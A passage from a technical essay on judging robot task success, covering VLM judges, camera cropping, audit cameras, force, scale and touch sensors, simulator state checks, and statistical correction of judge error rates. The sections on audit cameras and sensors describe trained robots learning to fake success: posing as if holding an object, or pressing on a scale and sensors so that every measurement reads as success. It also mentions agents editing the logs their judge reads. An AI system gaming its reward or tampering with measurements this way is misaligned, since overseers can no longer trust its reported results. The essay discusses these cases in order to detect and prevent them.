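| RoboFAC | 60 | 0.933 | 0.950 | +1.7 | 2 | 1 |
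| Robometer, simulated | 300 | 0.857 | 0.837 | −2.0 | 25 | 31 |
| BridgeDataV2-Fail | 100 | 0.780 | 0.740 | −4.0 | 5 | 9 |
| PhAIL (bin to bin) | 80 | 0.918 | 0.873 | −4.5 | 3 | 9 |

The mean gain is 2.3 points in the paper's table and 2.4 in its abstract, apparently because of rounding. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a difference that large would arise less than 0.2% of the time. The table omits the source that contains only failures, where the judge rejected 15 of 30 with cropping and 17 without it.

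Half of the net improvement comes from SimplerEnv. Without it, cropping corrected 165 verdicts and made 134 correct ones wrong, a difference that chance would produce about 8% of the time. Leaving out the best source is a harsh test, but it shows that the average is a poor guide to how cropping would perform on a new set of recordings. The SimplerEnv gain also disappeared when Gemma judged the pictures using the same rectangles.

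Tight crops may explain some of the losses, because they can cut out the object that the robot should have moved, and half of the BridgeDataV2-Fail failures involve the wrong object. The score also depends on the localizer. Gemma's score on UR5-Fail fell from 0.842 to 0.727 when it drew its own rectangles, but was 0.849 with Gemini's.

Navasardyan and colleagues also tried other ways of focusing on the region, with Gemini drawing the rectangles and Gemma judging. The mean score was 0.768 with the full frame, 0.787 with the crop, and 0.784 with everything outside the rectangle blacked out. Enlarging the crop to the original frame size gave 0.774. Blacking out the surroundings worked almost as well as cropping, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing distractions.

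This would explain why cropping helped so little on assembly, where it corrected a net three verdicts out of 124. A crop can't add detail that the camera failed to record. A close-up camera would record more, but the experiment didn't test one. The results suggest trying a crop first when the judge overlooks something visible in the recording, and moving the camera when even a person can't see the answer in the enlarged picture.

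### Letting the judge choose where to look

The localizer chooses one region and keeps it for the whole recording. A more flexible judge could look at the full scene and zoom in on whatever is unclear. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 can do this by writing short programs that enlarge parts of a picture. When it read gauges and other instruments, zooming raised its success rate from 86% to 93%. But Google DeepMind switched the feature off for the success-detection tests, so the gain may not carry over to judging robots.

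*FoveaVLA* applies the idea to controlling a robot. Its policy has no wrist camera, but selects regions of the outside camera's picture and receives close-ups of them. It succeeded in 70.8% of trials, compared with 52.1% for π0.5 with a wrist camera. In scenes with distracting objects, the success rates were 58.3% and 25.0%. The two policies also differ in other ways, but the result makes it plausible that well-chosen crops can replace some of what a wrist camera provides.

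A judge that steers a real camera could also look behind the gripper, but it would need a rule for when to stop looking. If it stops at the first view that looks like success, it follows the "either view may pass" rule in the table above, which has the highest rate of false successes.

### A camera that training never uses

When a judge's verdicts are used to train a robot, the robot can learn to look successful on every camera the judge uses, even if it hasn't completed the task. A developer can set aside one extra camera that records every attempt and use its pictures only to check a sample of the verdicts. Neither the policy nor the reward model ever receives these pictures.

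In the invented grasping example, the raters' pass rate rose from 61% to 80% as the robot learned only to pose as if it were holding the object. The check could catch this because an audit camera at the side would clearly show the gap between hand and object. Raters in the example accept 10% of the failures they can see, so they would pass only 10% of the poses from that angle.

The warning sign is a change in how much the two cameras disagree. They will disagree somewhat even before training because each has its own blind spots, so the developer has to measure the disagreement then and repeatedly during training. Comparing their verdicts on the same attempts is more sensitive than comparing their success rates, where opposite errors can cancel out.

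An audit camera reveals when a view is blocked or misleading, but it won't correct a judge that misreads the images. Robometer, for example, would probably have rewarded the wrong drawer even from a second angle. A person, or at least a different model, should therefore judge the audit images.

The camera also loses its value if developers use its verdicts to train or select policies. Adding the verdicts to the reward has this effect directly. Choosing the best of twenty trained policies by audit score has it more slowly, because a policy that happens to fool both cameras is more likely to be chosen. Developers who make many such choices could move the camera from time to time or keep another one for the final evaluation.

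A camera held back for the audit can't help the reward model give better scores. If the only other camera looks straight down, the side view is probably more useful to the reward model, because it removes the policy's incentive to line things up for the overhead camera. With three well-separated cameras, the reward model can use two and the audit can use the third. No published experiment with robots appears to have compared these arrangements. A policy that is no longer training can't adapt to the judge, so in a one-off evaluation the judge should get every view that helps.

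## Checking the outcome with physical sensors and state checks

Some facts that determine whether a task succeeded aren't visible to any camera. A connector can look fully inserted before its latch has caught, and a closed carton looks the same whether it is full or empty. A scale, a force sensor or a switch can often settle such cases in seconds. But each instrument measures only one quantity, and someone has to write the rule for judging success from its reading.

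### Matching the instrument to the fact

The rules in this table are examples, and their numbers depend on the task.

| Fact to establish | Instrument | Rule for success | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot poured 200 g into a cup | Scale under the cup | The weight rose by 190 to 210 g | The reading drifts, the hand rests on the cup, or water lands beside the cup |
| The peg is seated | Force sensor at the wrist, plus the arm's height | The force rises sharply at full depth and not before | The peg jams, or slides up between the fingers |
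| The hand holds the object | Gripper width or touch sensors | The fingers stop at the object's width and stay there after the lift | The object is too thin to register, or another object has the same width |
| The part is in position | Markers or motion capture | The part is within 5 mm and 5° of its target | Something hides a marker, or the part is in place but loose |
| The door is closed or the plug connected | Switch or electrical contact | The circuit closes and stays closed for two seconds | The switch sticks, the contacts touch before the latch catches, or the wire leads to another door |

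For the pouring task, the program records the weight before the attempt and subtracts it from the weight afterwards. If the gripper presses lightly on the cup, with a force of half a newton, the scale reads 51 g too high, and a robot that poured only 150 g passes. Waiting until the arm has withdrawn removes this error. A scale that drifts by 2 g a minute is 10 g off after five minutes, so the program should set it to zero just before each attempt. A second scale under the jug would reveal water that missed the first scale. Neither scale can distinguish water in the cup from water spilled around it, so this check still needs a camera.

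A robot can also weigh an object in its hand with a force sensor at the wrist, but the sensor also measures the gripper's weight. Tilting a 0.7 kg gripper by 20° lowers the force along the sensor's axis by 0.41 newtons, the weight of a 42 g object. A program that ignores the tilt could therefore miss a small part in the hand or report one that isn't there.

In *REASSEMBLE*, Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues (2025) corrected for this when they recorded people steering a robot arm to assemble and take apart a standard board. They moved the arm to six orientations and used the readings to calculate the gripper's mass, its centre of mass and the sensor's constant error. In their recordings of a peg being put down, the measured force reflects the peg's weight until the gripper opens, then returns to nearly zero.

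### Whether the hand picked anything up

Automatic checks of grasping go back to the first very large experiments. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained a grasping policy on more than 580,000 attempts by seven robot arms, too many for people to label. After each attempt, the arm moved out of the camera's view and the system photographed the bin of objects. The robot then opened its gripper over the bin, and the system took a second photograph. Comparing the two photographs meant the camera didn't have to see what was between the fingers. If enough pixels had changed, something had fallen from the gripper, so the grasp counted as a success.

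The check missed some small objects because they changed too few pixels. When the team examined 28 grasps that the check had counted as failures, three were successes. The main test of 714 grasps had a success rate of 96.1%, which corresponds to 28 failures. If they are the same grasps, the correction raises the rate only to 96.5%. Examining failures can't reveal false successes, which could occur if another object in the bin rolled over between the two photographs. The check also accepts any object, which suits the instruction "pick something up" but not "pick up the red cup".

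The timing of a check can also change its result. The robots often lifted a soft toy octopus by one tentacle, and in one example the policy ended the attempt while the octopus was still in the air. The octopus slipped out as the arm rose further, and the check recorded a failure. A judge that saw only the frames from before the policy stopped would probably have called it a success.

Touch sensors can warn of a failed grasp earlier, before the robot lifts the object. Calandra, Owens and colleagues (2017), in *The Feeling of Success*, fitted a gripper with soft gel pads and used a small camera behind each pad to film how the gel deformed. They recorded 9,269 grasps of 106 objects and trained models to predict, once the fingers had closed, whether the object would stay in the gripper when lifted. On objects that were not in the training data, the models were right 68.8% of the time with an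 outside camera, 75.6% with touch and 77.8% with both, compared with a chance level of 61.8%.

They then had the robot use these predictions to choose its grasps, with ten trials on each of twelve new objects. It held the object in 94% of trials when it used camera and touch, and in 80% when it used the camera alone. The camera-only version sometimes tried to lift an object that one finger wasn't touching, a mistake the version with touch never made.

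These results concern predictions, and judging a grasp after the lift should be easier. The labels for the finished grasps came mostly from a classifier that read the same gel pads two seconds after the lift, and people corrected the unclear cases. A faulty pad could therefore distort both the prediction and the label it was scored against, which may have made touch sensing look slightly more accurate than it was.

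The pads also wear out. One finger's gel tore more often and needed more replacements, and the model that used only that finger scored 73.8%, compared with 75.3% for the model that used only the other finger. Calandra and colleagues suggest that the replacements made the first finger's readings less consistent, though a gap this small could be due to chance.

Touch sensing can also produce false successes. The three-fingered hand in *Tactile Model O* (2019) used touch to predict whether its grasp would hold once it lifted the object. The predictions were correct for 98% of the grasps that held but only 82% of those that failed, so nearly one in five failed grasps were wrongly predicted to succeed. A second reading after the lift, perhaps with a gentle shake, would catch many of these errors with little extra effort.

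### Markers on furniture parts

*FurnitureBench* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used markers to score robots that assemble small 3D-printed furniture. Each part carries several markers, which are printed square patterns similar to QR codes. Two cameras film the table, one from the front and one from the rear, and a program calculates each marker's position and tilt from the images. The program discards readings that differ sharply from the last five, then averages the rest across cameras and markers.

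Two parts count as assembled if their position relative to each other matches a stored example to within 7 mm along each axis and their orientations agree to within about 16° (a cosine of 0.96 in the paper). Using relative positions is a good choice because the verdict doesn't change when the robot pushes the whole table top aside.

The team still relied on people for scoring. While collecting demonstrations, operators corrected wrong rewards, which could arise when something hid a marker or the program misread one. In tests of trained robots, a person judged each step of the assembly.

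A part can also be within the tolerance without being fastened. The robot has to turn a table leg about one and a half times to screw it in. A leg that is exactly one turn short has the correct orientation but sits too high by the distance the thread rises per turn. If that distance is less than 7 mm, the rule accepts the loose leg. A smaller tolerance helps only if the markers are accurate enough. An error of 2° in a marker's tilt shifts the calculated position of a point 10 cm away by 3.5 mm.

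Motion capture, which tracks reflective markers with dedicated cameras, can be more precise but may interfere with other instruments. Sliwowski and colleagues used it only at the start of each recording, to locate the assembly board, because the motion-capture lighting triggered false signals in an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness. They also note that pulling a plug too hard can move the board. A check based on the starting position would then compare the plug's position with the socket's old position.

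### Force and sound in assembly recordings

Camera-based judges did little better than chance on FailBench's assembly recordings, which came from REASSEMBLE. The original recordings also include forces and torques in all directions, measured by a sensor at the wrist, and sound from three microphones, one of them attached to the gripper.

A judge could use force readings to check whether a waterproof connector has been plugged in. On average across many demonstrations, the connector travels freely for the first fifth of the movement, then touches the board, and the operator searches for the socket. About three-quarters of the way through, the force drops briefly as the plug lines up with the socket, and then the gripper presses down until the connector snaps into place. An attempt that misses the socket should lack this sequence, even if the final picture looks right. But the average doesn't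 show how reliably a program could recognise the sequence in a single attempt.

The people who steered the arm could feel some of these forces because their control device pushed back with about a third of the measured force. This helped them sense whether a peg had lined up with its hole. They described their actions aloud during the recording, and the team later checked the action and success labels against the videos. The labels may therefore reflect evidence that isn't available to someone judging from the video alone.

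Navasardyan and colleagues gave FailBench's judges the instruction and the pictures but no force or sound data, so their results can't show whether those signals would have helped. *M2R2* (2025) combines the cameras in REASSEMBLE with force, sound from the gripper's microphone and the arm's motion, but it uses them to find where one action ends and the next begins, not to judge success.

In *RoboTacDex*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 6,000 demonstrations on a humanoid robot with four cameras and force sensors in every fingertip. The policies they tested used only the head camera and joint positions.

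REASSEMBLE could be used to test directly whether force and sound help a judge, since it contains 4,551 actions, 516 of them failures. The same judge could rate all the failures and an equal number of successes from pictures alone, then with a plot of the force, and then with the sound. With that many attempts, the margin of error would be about plus or minus three percentage points, compared with nine for the 124 attempts in FailBench. The test should separate connectors that snap into place from pegs that slide in, because only the connectors make a click that could help the judge.

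### Correct readings and an incomplete rule

State checks in a simulator can misjudge success even though they have access to the exact position of every object. On the 6,500 rollouts that Lyu and colleagues used to test their judge, PROVE, the success tests built into RoboCasa365 matched the human labels only 69.1% of the time.

Three of the false successes show why. In one, the robot had to place a mug under a coffee dispenser. The test checked only that the mug was near the dispenser and the gripper was away from it, so it accepted a mug lying on its side. In another, the robot had to lower the heat under a kettle but raised it instead, and the test passed because the knob was still within the range accepted as low. In the third, the test accepted a blender lid that touched the blender without covering the opening. All three readings were correct, but the rules left out the mug's orientation,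 the knob's starting angle and the lid's coverage.

PROVE lists the conditions for success in three steps before it checks the outcome. Its model first writes a list from the instruction alone, which tends to require too much, such as the robot closing a cabinet door that was open from the start. The model revises the list after seeing the opening scene and the target object, and again after seeing the generated picture of the goal. It then has to confirm every condition in 18 images taken by three cameras over the last second.

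| Basis for the list of conditions | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 17.0% | 17.8% | 82.5% |
| Plus opening scene and target object | 18.0% | 7.8% | 87.9% |
| Plus generated picture of the goal | 5.8% | 1.2% | 96.8% |

The opening scene mainly removed unnecessary demands, and the goal picture mainly made the remaining conditions more precise. When the model could also see the goal picture while checking the outcome, agreement fell to 90.4%, probably because a generated picture shows only one of many acceptable results and the model rejected some of the others.

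The team then used both methods to score four other policies, each on 6,500 rollouts.

| Policy | Success by the simulator's test | Success by PROVE |
|---|---|---|
| Awomo-0.5I | 86.8% | 46.3% |
| RLDX-1 | 70.0% | 40.1% |
| PRTS | 66.1% | 43.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.1% | 41.1% |

RLDX-1 fell from second place to last, although its one-point gap to GR00T N1.5 could be due to chance. The two methods disagreed on 8,677 of the 26,000 rollouts. Human annotators watched videos of all of these disputed rollouts without seeing either verdict, and agreed with PROVE on 8,280 (95.4%).

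That figure covers only rollouts on which the methods disagreed. Nobody reviewed the 17,323 on which they agreed, so PROVE's overall accuracy is unknown. If both methods were right on all of those, PROVE was right on 98.5% of all rollouts and the simulator's test on 68.2%. Any mistakes they share would lower both figures by the same amount. The audit therefore gives strong evidence for the 30-percentage-point gap, but only an upper limit on each method's accuracy.

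The published rates also show that in about 7,700 of the 8,677 disagreements, the simulator's test reported a success and PROVE a failure. In the earlier comparison with human labels, which used a fifth policy, the test undercounted successes. It accepted 22.3% of the failures but rejected 37.2% of the successes, so it would have reported a success rate of 46% when the human labels gave 58%. The same set of rules thus underrated one policy by 12 points and overrated four others by roughly 12 to 40 points, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the results.

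Most of PROVE's 206 errors on the labeled rollouts involved starting an appliance or closing something completely, where success could depend on a gap of a millimetre. People also labeled the rollouts from pictures, so their labels may be wrong in the same cases. A position reading would be better evidence for these tasks, provided the rule checked for the right position. All of these results come from one simulator, and the pictures of the target object relied on simulator data, which a real robot would have to replace with another source.

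A better rule for judging success also seems to work better as a training reward. Lyu and colleagues trained one policy on 15 tasks with each of three rewards. Its success rate rose from 50.2% to 52.0% with the simulator's test, to 54.6% with verdicts from a faster model trained to imitate PROVE, and to 56.6% when that model also gave partial credit for near misses. However, PROVE scored the results, which gave an advantage to the policies trained with its imitator.

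Evaluators who write their own state checks can work in the same order. They can list the conditions before seeing any outcome, including those that depend on the starting state, and then look for a situation that meets every condition but is plainly a failure. A few minutes of this would uncover cases like the mug on its side.

### One peg, three kinds of evidence

Suppose that a hole contains a spring clip, which catches a groove in the peg at a depth of 20 mm. The criterion is that the peg is in the hole named in the instruction and that the clip holds it. The clip lets go at a pull of 12 newtons, whereas friction alone holds a loose peg only up to 2 newtons. (All the numbers are invented.)

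After the arm withdraws, a camera shows which hole the peg is in and whether it leans. The force trace should rise to about 10 newtons at 20 mm, then drop suddenly as the clip snaps shut. Finally, the gripper grips the peg again and pulls upwards with 5 newtons for one second. If the clip has caught, the gripper should move less than a millimetre.

| What happened | Camera | Force trace | Pull test | Verdict |
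|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped in the right hole | Pass | Pass | Pass | Success |
| Stopped 2 mm short | Pass | No snap | Comes out | Failure |
| Jammed at an angle | Unclear | High force at 9 mm | Pass | Failure |
| Clipped in the neighbouring hole | Wrong hole | Pass | Pass | Failure |
| Clipped, but the fingers slip during the pull | Pass | Pass | Hand moves | Repeat the pull |

Anyone relying on only one kind of evidence would misjudge at least one of these cases. The missing 2 mm isn't visible on camera, the force trace is the same in either hole, and a jammed peg resists the pull as well as a clipped one.

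The depth in the force trace can be wrong because it is calculated from the positions of the arm's joints. If the peg has slid up 2 mm between the fingers, the calculated depth is 20 mm when the peg is only 18 mm deep. The check in Bedi's simulation had the same weakness. In this example, the missing snap would still reveal the failure.

Suppose the camera and the force trace each pass 95% of properly clipped pegs, and the pull test passes 97%. If their errors are independent, all three pass only 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 87.5%, so a rule that requires all three to pass would reject about one good insertion in eight. The program should therefore check again when the results disagree. In the last row, a new picture would show the peg still in place, which means that the fingers slipped and the pull didn't test whether the peg was clipped in. If a second pull gives no clear result, the verdict is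 "cannot tell" until a person measures the peg.

A pull test also changes the outcome, because it removes a peg that was not fully inserted. The program has to save a picture taken before the pull, and any peg that comes out has to be counted as a failed insertion under the success criterion.

### Sensors that the robot can influence

Using several instruments protects well against accidental errors, because one fault rarely affects them all. This protection fails when a robot is trained on their combined result, because a single movement may affect every instrument.

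Suppose a robot is rewarded for pouring water only when a scale shows 200 g, a float switch in the cup has risen, and a camera detects no empty space below the rim. A robot that pushes its fingers into the empty cup could press down the scale, lift the float and block the camera's view at the same time. The push would earn the full reward every time, so training would reinforce it once the robot found it, as with the deceptive grasping pose.

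Measurement tampering occurs when a system changes the measurements so that they indicate a good result that didn't occur. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) addresses how to tell whether all the measurements are positive because the outcome is good or because something interfered with them. Counting how many sensors agree can't settle this, since they all agree in both cases. The paper leaves training a policy and measuring success more directly to future work, so it is better evidence that the problem is worth studying than of how readily a robot would learn to tamper.

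How a reading changes over time can help when its final value doesn't. Water poured at 40 g a second takes five seconds to bring a scale to 200 g, whereas pushing on the scale produces the same reading almost at once. But if the reward includes a test of how fast the reading rises, the robot may learn to push slowly. A measurement that isn't used in training, like the audit camera, is safer if the robot also can't reach it. For example, a person could move a sample of the cups to another scale. The same precaution applies to a software agent that can edit both the log and the database its judge reads.

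Reading the scale only after the arm has withdrawn would keep the robot from passing the check by pushing on the scale, but the robot could still leave a 200 g wrench in the cup. The scale would then correctly measure the weight of the wrong object. A person looking into the cup would notice the wrench at once, and a camera directly above the cup would also show it.

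## Auditing the judge and correcting the score

A person can weigh some of the cups on another scale to catch a robot that cheats. Comparing those weights with the judge's verdicts also shows how often the judge is wrong, and an evaluator can use that error rate to correct the reported success rate. Without such an audit, an evaluator can rank a worse robot above a better one.

### Drawing the sample and labeling it

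An audit starts with a separate random sample of rollouts from each system in the comparison, because a judge that rarely passes one robot's failures may often pass another's. Each sample has to include rollouts that the judge rejected, because checking only the accepted ones measures the judge's precision but doesn't find the successes it missed.

People then label the sample using better evidence than the judge had, such as a second camera, a depth measurement or the web shop's database. Two raters should work independently, without knowing which system produced a rollout or what the judge decided. Any mistakes they make will count against the judge. If 5 of 50 rollouts labeled as failures had succeeded, a flawless judge would accept all five and appear to have a specificity of 0.90.

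Simulators supply labels automatically, and these may be good enough for choosing between judges. The thirteen judges ranked in almost the same order on FailBench's real and simulated recordings, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But simulated labels are a poor basis for estimating error rates on a real robot. Navasardyan and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.73 for RoboReward-8B on one of their two simulated sources and 0.48 on the other.

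Wu and Gao (2026), in *OSCAR*, describe a small audit of this kind. Like the model in the surgical study, OSCAR generates video of what a robot's movements would lead to. GPT-5 judged the generated videos from 32 frames and the instruction. To check GPT-5, Wu and Gao gave it 100 real recordings from RoboArena that already had human labels, half of them successes. The published rates correspond to these counts:

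| | GPT-5: success | GPT-5: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human label: success | 33 | 17 |
| Human label: failure | 5 | 45 |

GPT-5's recall was therefore 0.66 and its specificity 0.90. Choosing equal numbers of successes and failures doesn't distort either figure, because recall is calculated only from the successes and specificity only from the failures. It does affect precision, so the figure of 87% (33/38) applies only to a robot that succeeds half the time.

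The audit pooled the policies, so it can't show whether GPT-5 was more lenient towards some of them. It also tested GPT-5 on real recordings, whereas the verdicts that mattered were about generated ones. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, WorldGym, another project that tests policies in generated video, also checked its judge, GPT-4o, on real recordings before applying it to generated video. GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on those recordings, which came from one dataset, but averaged 0.69 on FailBench's wider mix of real and simulated recordings.

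### From the measured rate to the true rate

Let p be a robot's true success rate, R the judge's recall and S its specificity. The judge accepts a share R of the successes and a share 1 − S of the failures, so the measured success rate is

m = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − S)

Solving for p gives

p = (m − (1 − S)) / (R + S − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

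With GPT-5's error rates, a policy that succeeds 50% of the time has a measured rate of 0.50 × 0.66 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 38%. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time measures 27%. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 11. The correction recovers both true rates:

(0.380 − 0.10) / 0.56 = 0.50

(0.268 − 0.10) / 0.56 = 0.30

Wu and Gao conclude that GPT-5 underestimates success. This is true for the two policies above, but not for weak ones. Missed successes and false successes cancel out when a policy's true success rate is about 23%, and below that rate the judge overestimates success. For example, it would score a policy that succeeds 5% of the time at 13%, because it passes a tenth of the policy's many failures.

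The formula works only if R and S hold for the system being scored. Suppose the weaker policy often stops with the object right beside its goal, so the judge rejects only 60% of its failures. Its measured success rate is then 0.30 × 0.66 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 48%, which ranks it above the policy that succeeds half the time but has a measured rate of 38%. The weaker policy ranks higher whenever the judge's specificity on it is below 0.74.

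Correcting with pooled error rates makes this worse. If the evaluator assumes a specificity of 0.90 for both policies, the weaker policy's estimated success rate rises from 48% to 68%. With its own specificity of 0.60, the formula gives (0.478 − 0.40) / 0.26, which is 30% again. The audit therefore needs a sample from every system.

A correction can't make the score reliable if the judge is close to guessing. The correction divides by R + S − 1, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. With a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the best mean on FailBench, the divisor is 0.54, so any error in the measured rate nearly doubles. The best score on the assembly recordings, 0.60, gives a divisor of 0.20, which multiplies errors by five.

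The formula can also return an impossible number. If GPT-5 accepted 8% of a policy's rollouts, the estimated success rate would be −4%. Either the policy hardly ever succeeds and the acceptance rate fell below the expected 10% by chance, or the judge's specificity on this policy is higher than the 0.90 measured in the audit. Labeling more of that policy's rollouts would help distinguish these explanations.

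### How much uncertainty the audit leaves

The usual 95% margin for a share x, estimated from n rollouts, is 1.96 × √(x(1 − x)/n). With 50 successes and 50 failures, GPT-5's recall of 0.66 is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, and its specificity of 0.90 by about 8. Both margins carry over into the corrected rate, along with the sampling error in the measured rate. If the three estimates are independent, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

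Var(p) ≈ [Var(m) + p² Var(R) + (1 − p)² Var(S)] / (R + S − 1)²

The weights p² and (1 − p)² show where labels are most useful. For a robot that rarely succeeds, the result depends heavily on the specificity estimate and barely on recall, so it matters little that a random sample contains few successes.

Suppose the judge scores 500 rollouts of each policy, and each policy gets its own audit of 50 successes and 50 failures. The corrected rates are 50% ± 16 points and 30% ± 14 points. The margin on the 20-point difference is ±21 points, so the evaluator can't rule out that the policies are equally good. Using one shared audit would shrink that margin to ±12 points, but it requires assuming that the judge has the same error rates on both policies. The ranking reversal shows how wrong that assumption can be.

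### Joining a few human labels with many automatic ones

If the labeled rollouts are a random sample of the system's own rollouts, the share of them that succeeded is itself an estimate of the system's success rate, which the formula above ignores. For the policy that succeeds half the time, this estimate has a margin of ±10 points with 100 labels, while using the 100 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates gives ±16.

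The most efficient methods combine human labels with the judge's verdicts. One method takes the judge's success rate over all the rollouts and adds the average correction from the labeled ones. For example, if the judge accepts 38% of 500 rollouts, and people check a random 100 of the 500 and find 17 successes the judge missed and 5 failures it accepted, the estimated success rate is 38 + 17 − 5 = 50%. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and in machine learning it is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference.

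A slightly better version treats accepted and rejected rollouts separately. If 33 of the 38 accepted rollouts in the sample really succeeded, and so did 17 of the 62 rejected ones, the estimate is

0.38 × 33/38 + 0.62 × 17/62 = 0.50

The next table compares the methods for a policy with a true success rate of 50%, using 500 judged rollouts and 100 human labels. The judge has GPT-5's recall and specificity in every row except the last.

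| Method | Expected result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 38% | ±4 points |
| Correction from a separate audit (50 successes, 50 failures) | 50% | ±16 points |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±10 points |
| Difference estimator | 50% | ±9 points |
| Accepted and rejected rollouts separately | 50% | ±8 points |
| The same, with a judge whose recall and specificity are 0.95 | 50% | ±6 points |

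Using the judge alone gives the smallest margin of error, but it is the only method that gives a wrong estimate. A paper that reports 38% ± 4 looks more precise than one that reports 50% ± 8, but the true rate is far outside the first paper's range of 34% to 42%.

The table also shows that a mediocre judge adds little. With GPT-5's verdicts, 100 labels are about as informative as 136 labels without them. With the better judge in the last row, they are about as informative as 284. An evaluator who can label 100 rollouts may therefore gain more by improving the camera position or the written criterion than by running thousands of extra rollouts for a weak judge to score.

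These methods correct each system's score using its own rollouts, so they don't assume that the judge is equally strict with every system. With 100 labels per policy, and with accepted and rejected rollouts treated separately, the margin on the 20-point difference falls to ±11. The formula with recall and specificity is still useful when a laboratory uses one judge for many similar evaluations and can't label a fresh sample each time. Evaluators should report both error rates in either case, since the corrected score alone doesn't show which mistakes the judge makes.

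### How many trials

Even if every trial is judged correctly, a success rate based on few trials is imprecise. Navasardyan and colleagues, citing Badithela and colleagues' *Reliable and scalable robot policy evaluation with imperfect simulators* (2025), note that comparisons on real robots typically use 20 to 30 trials per policy, too few to distinguish policies with confidence. With 25 trials, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points.

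An evaluator with a perfect judge needs about 90 rollouts per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 50% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level. With GPT-5's error rates, the measured difference is only 11 points, and the evaluator needs about 270 rollouts per policy, which triples the robot time. This is the favourable case, where the judge errs equally on both policies.

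Zhou and colleagues report that their automated system, AutoEval, runs about 500 rollouts in 24 hours and needs a person to step in about three times. At that rate, testing two policies with 270 rollouts each would take little more than a day. But extra rollouts reduce only the random error, so the better policy's uncorrected score would still be 38% after a million rollouts.

### What a high correlation can hide

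Many papers support an automatic evaluation with only the correlation between its success rates and the real ones across several policies. That correlation can be almost perfect even when a large share of the individual verdicts are wrong.

The first formula in this section shows why. With GPT-5's error rates, the measured rate is m = 0.10 + 0.56p, a straight line. If the judge has the same error rates on every policy, the measured rates all lie on that line, and apart from sampling noise their correlation with the true rates is exactly 1. Yet 22% of the judge's verdicts on a policy that succeeds half the time are wrong. Even a judge with a recall and specificity of 0.55 would produce a straight line, but it would be much flatter, and sampling noise could easily obscure it.

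In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the success rates of six RoboArena policies, using 90 sessions that all six had attempted. For each of the 540 attempts, their video model used the first picture and the recorded movements to generate what would happen next, and GPT-5 judged the result. The estimated success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. The published rank statistics imply that 13 of the 15 pairs of policies were ranked correctly, and that the other two were tied in either the real or the estimated rates.

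This is good evidence that the method could rank these six policies in these sessions, but six policies are too few to show much more. A standard calculation that treats them as a random sample from a larger population puts the correlation anywhere between 0.84 and 0.998. The correlation also doesn't show how the method would handle another policy whose failures look different, particularly one trained on GPT-5's verdicts.

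It also doesn't show how many of the 540 verdicts were right. Tu and colleagues had a human label for the real attempt behind every generated video, so they could have counted how many verdicts matched, but they report only the rates for whole policies.

The small average error is a little puzzling. If GPT-5 erred here as it did in Wu and Gao's audit, it would underestimate a true success rate of 50% by 12 points. The average error could then be 2.4 points only if most of the six policies had true rates near 23%. Alternatively, two errors may cancel. In the surgical study, generated videos showed too many successes, and a strict judge would offset that. If something similar happened here, replacing GPT-5 with a more accurate judge could make the estimated success rates less accurate. Human labels for a sample of the generated videos would show which explanation is right.

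Wu and Gao's own comparison shows that more accurate estimates can have a lower correlation. Their estimated success rates for seven policies were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with Tu and colleagues' 2.4, but the correlation was lower, at 0.852. This is probably because small errors reduce correlation more when the policies' success rates are close together than when they are spread out. With seven policies, 0.852 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.98.

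*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of spread most clearly. Eight VLMs compared pairs of videos from a simulation matched to a real robot and chose the better performance in each pair. The resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.978 with the real success rates of six policies. Three of those policies succeeded in 54% to 66% of real trials, and the other three in 2% to 7%. An evaluator that simply scored the first three policies 1 and the other three 0 would have reached a correlation of 0.990.

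Unlike Tu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also checked individual choices. On 200 pairs of videos, the VLMs agreed with the majority of three people 91.9% of the time on average. On a second set of tasks, entirely in simulation, agreement was 82.9%, so about one choice in six differed from the human one, yet the correlation was still 0.924. In that second test, the VLM that agreed with people most often (87.0%) had a slightly lower rank correlation than the one that agreed least often (78.0%), at 0.813 against 0.829. These figures measure agreement on preferences rather than on task completion, but for completion too, a correlation across a few policies is a poor substitute for counting correct verdicts.

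One of their checks needs no human labels. They swapped the order of the two videos, and the VLMs chose the same video as before in 91.5% of cases. When two performances were nearly equal, the models tended to choose whichever video came first. This kind of check can expose an unreliable judge with little effort, but it would miss one that is consistently wrong.

### What a second and third judge add

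Combining several models might remove errors without human labels, because the thirteen judges in FailBench often failed on different rollouts. For every pair of judges, Navasardyan and colleagues divided the number of rollouts both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong, so identical errors give 1 and errors with no overlap give 0. The average over the 78 pairs was 0.28. The highest was 0.82, for RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, which both output "failure" almost regardless of the recording.

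Yet the majority vote of the three strongest models beat the best one alone by only two points. The low overlap between the errors of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma is less promising than it looks, because at 0.27 it is nearly twice what independent errors would produce. Each model misjudged roughly a quarter of the rollouts. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 6% of the rollouts and at least one on about 44%, an overlap of 0.14.

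The published figures are enough to estimate how well the vote could do. A majority is wrong whenever at least two of its three members are. If the third member was Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which ranked third, the error rates and overlaps imply that the three pairs were jointly wrong on about 10.6%, 13.2% and 10.7% of the rollouts. These add up to 34.5%, but the 134 rollouts (6.1%) that all three members misjudged are counted three times. Subtracting the two extra counts leaves about 22%, which agrees with the vote's score of 0.78.

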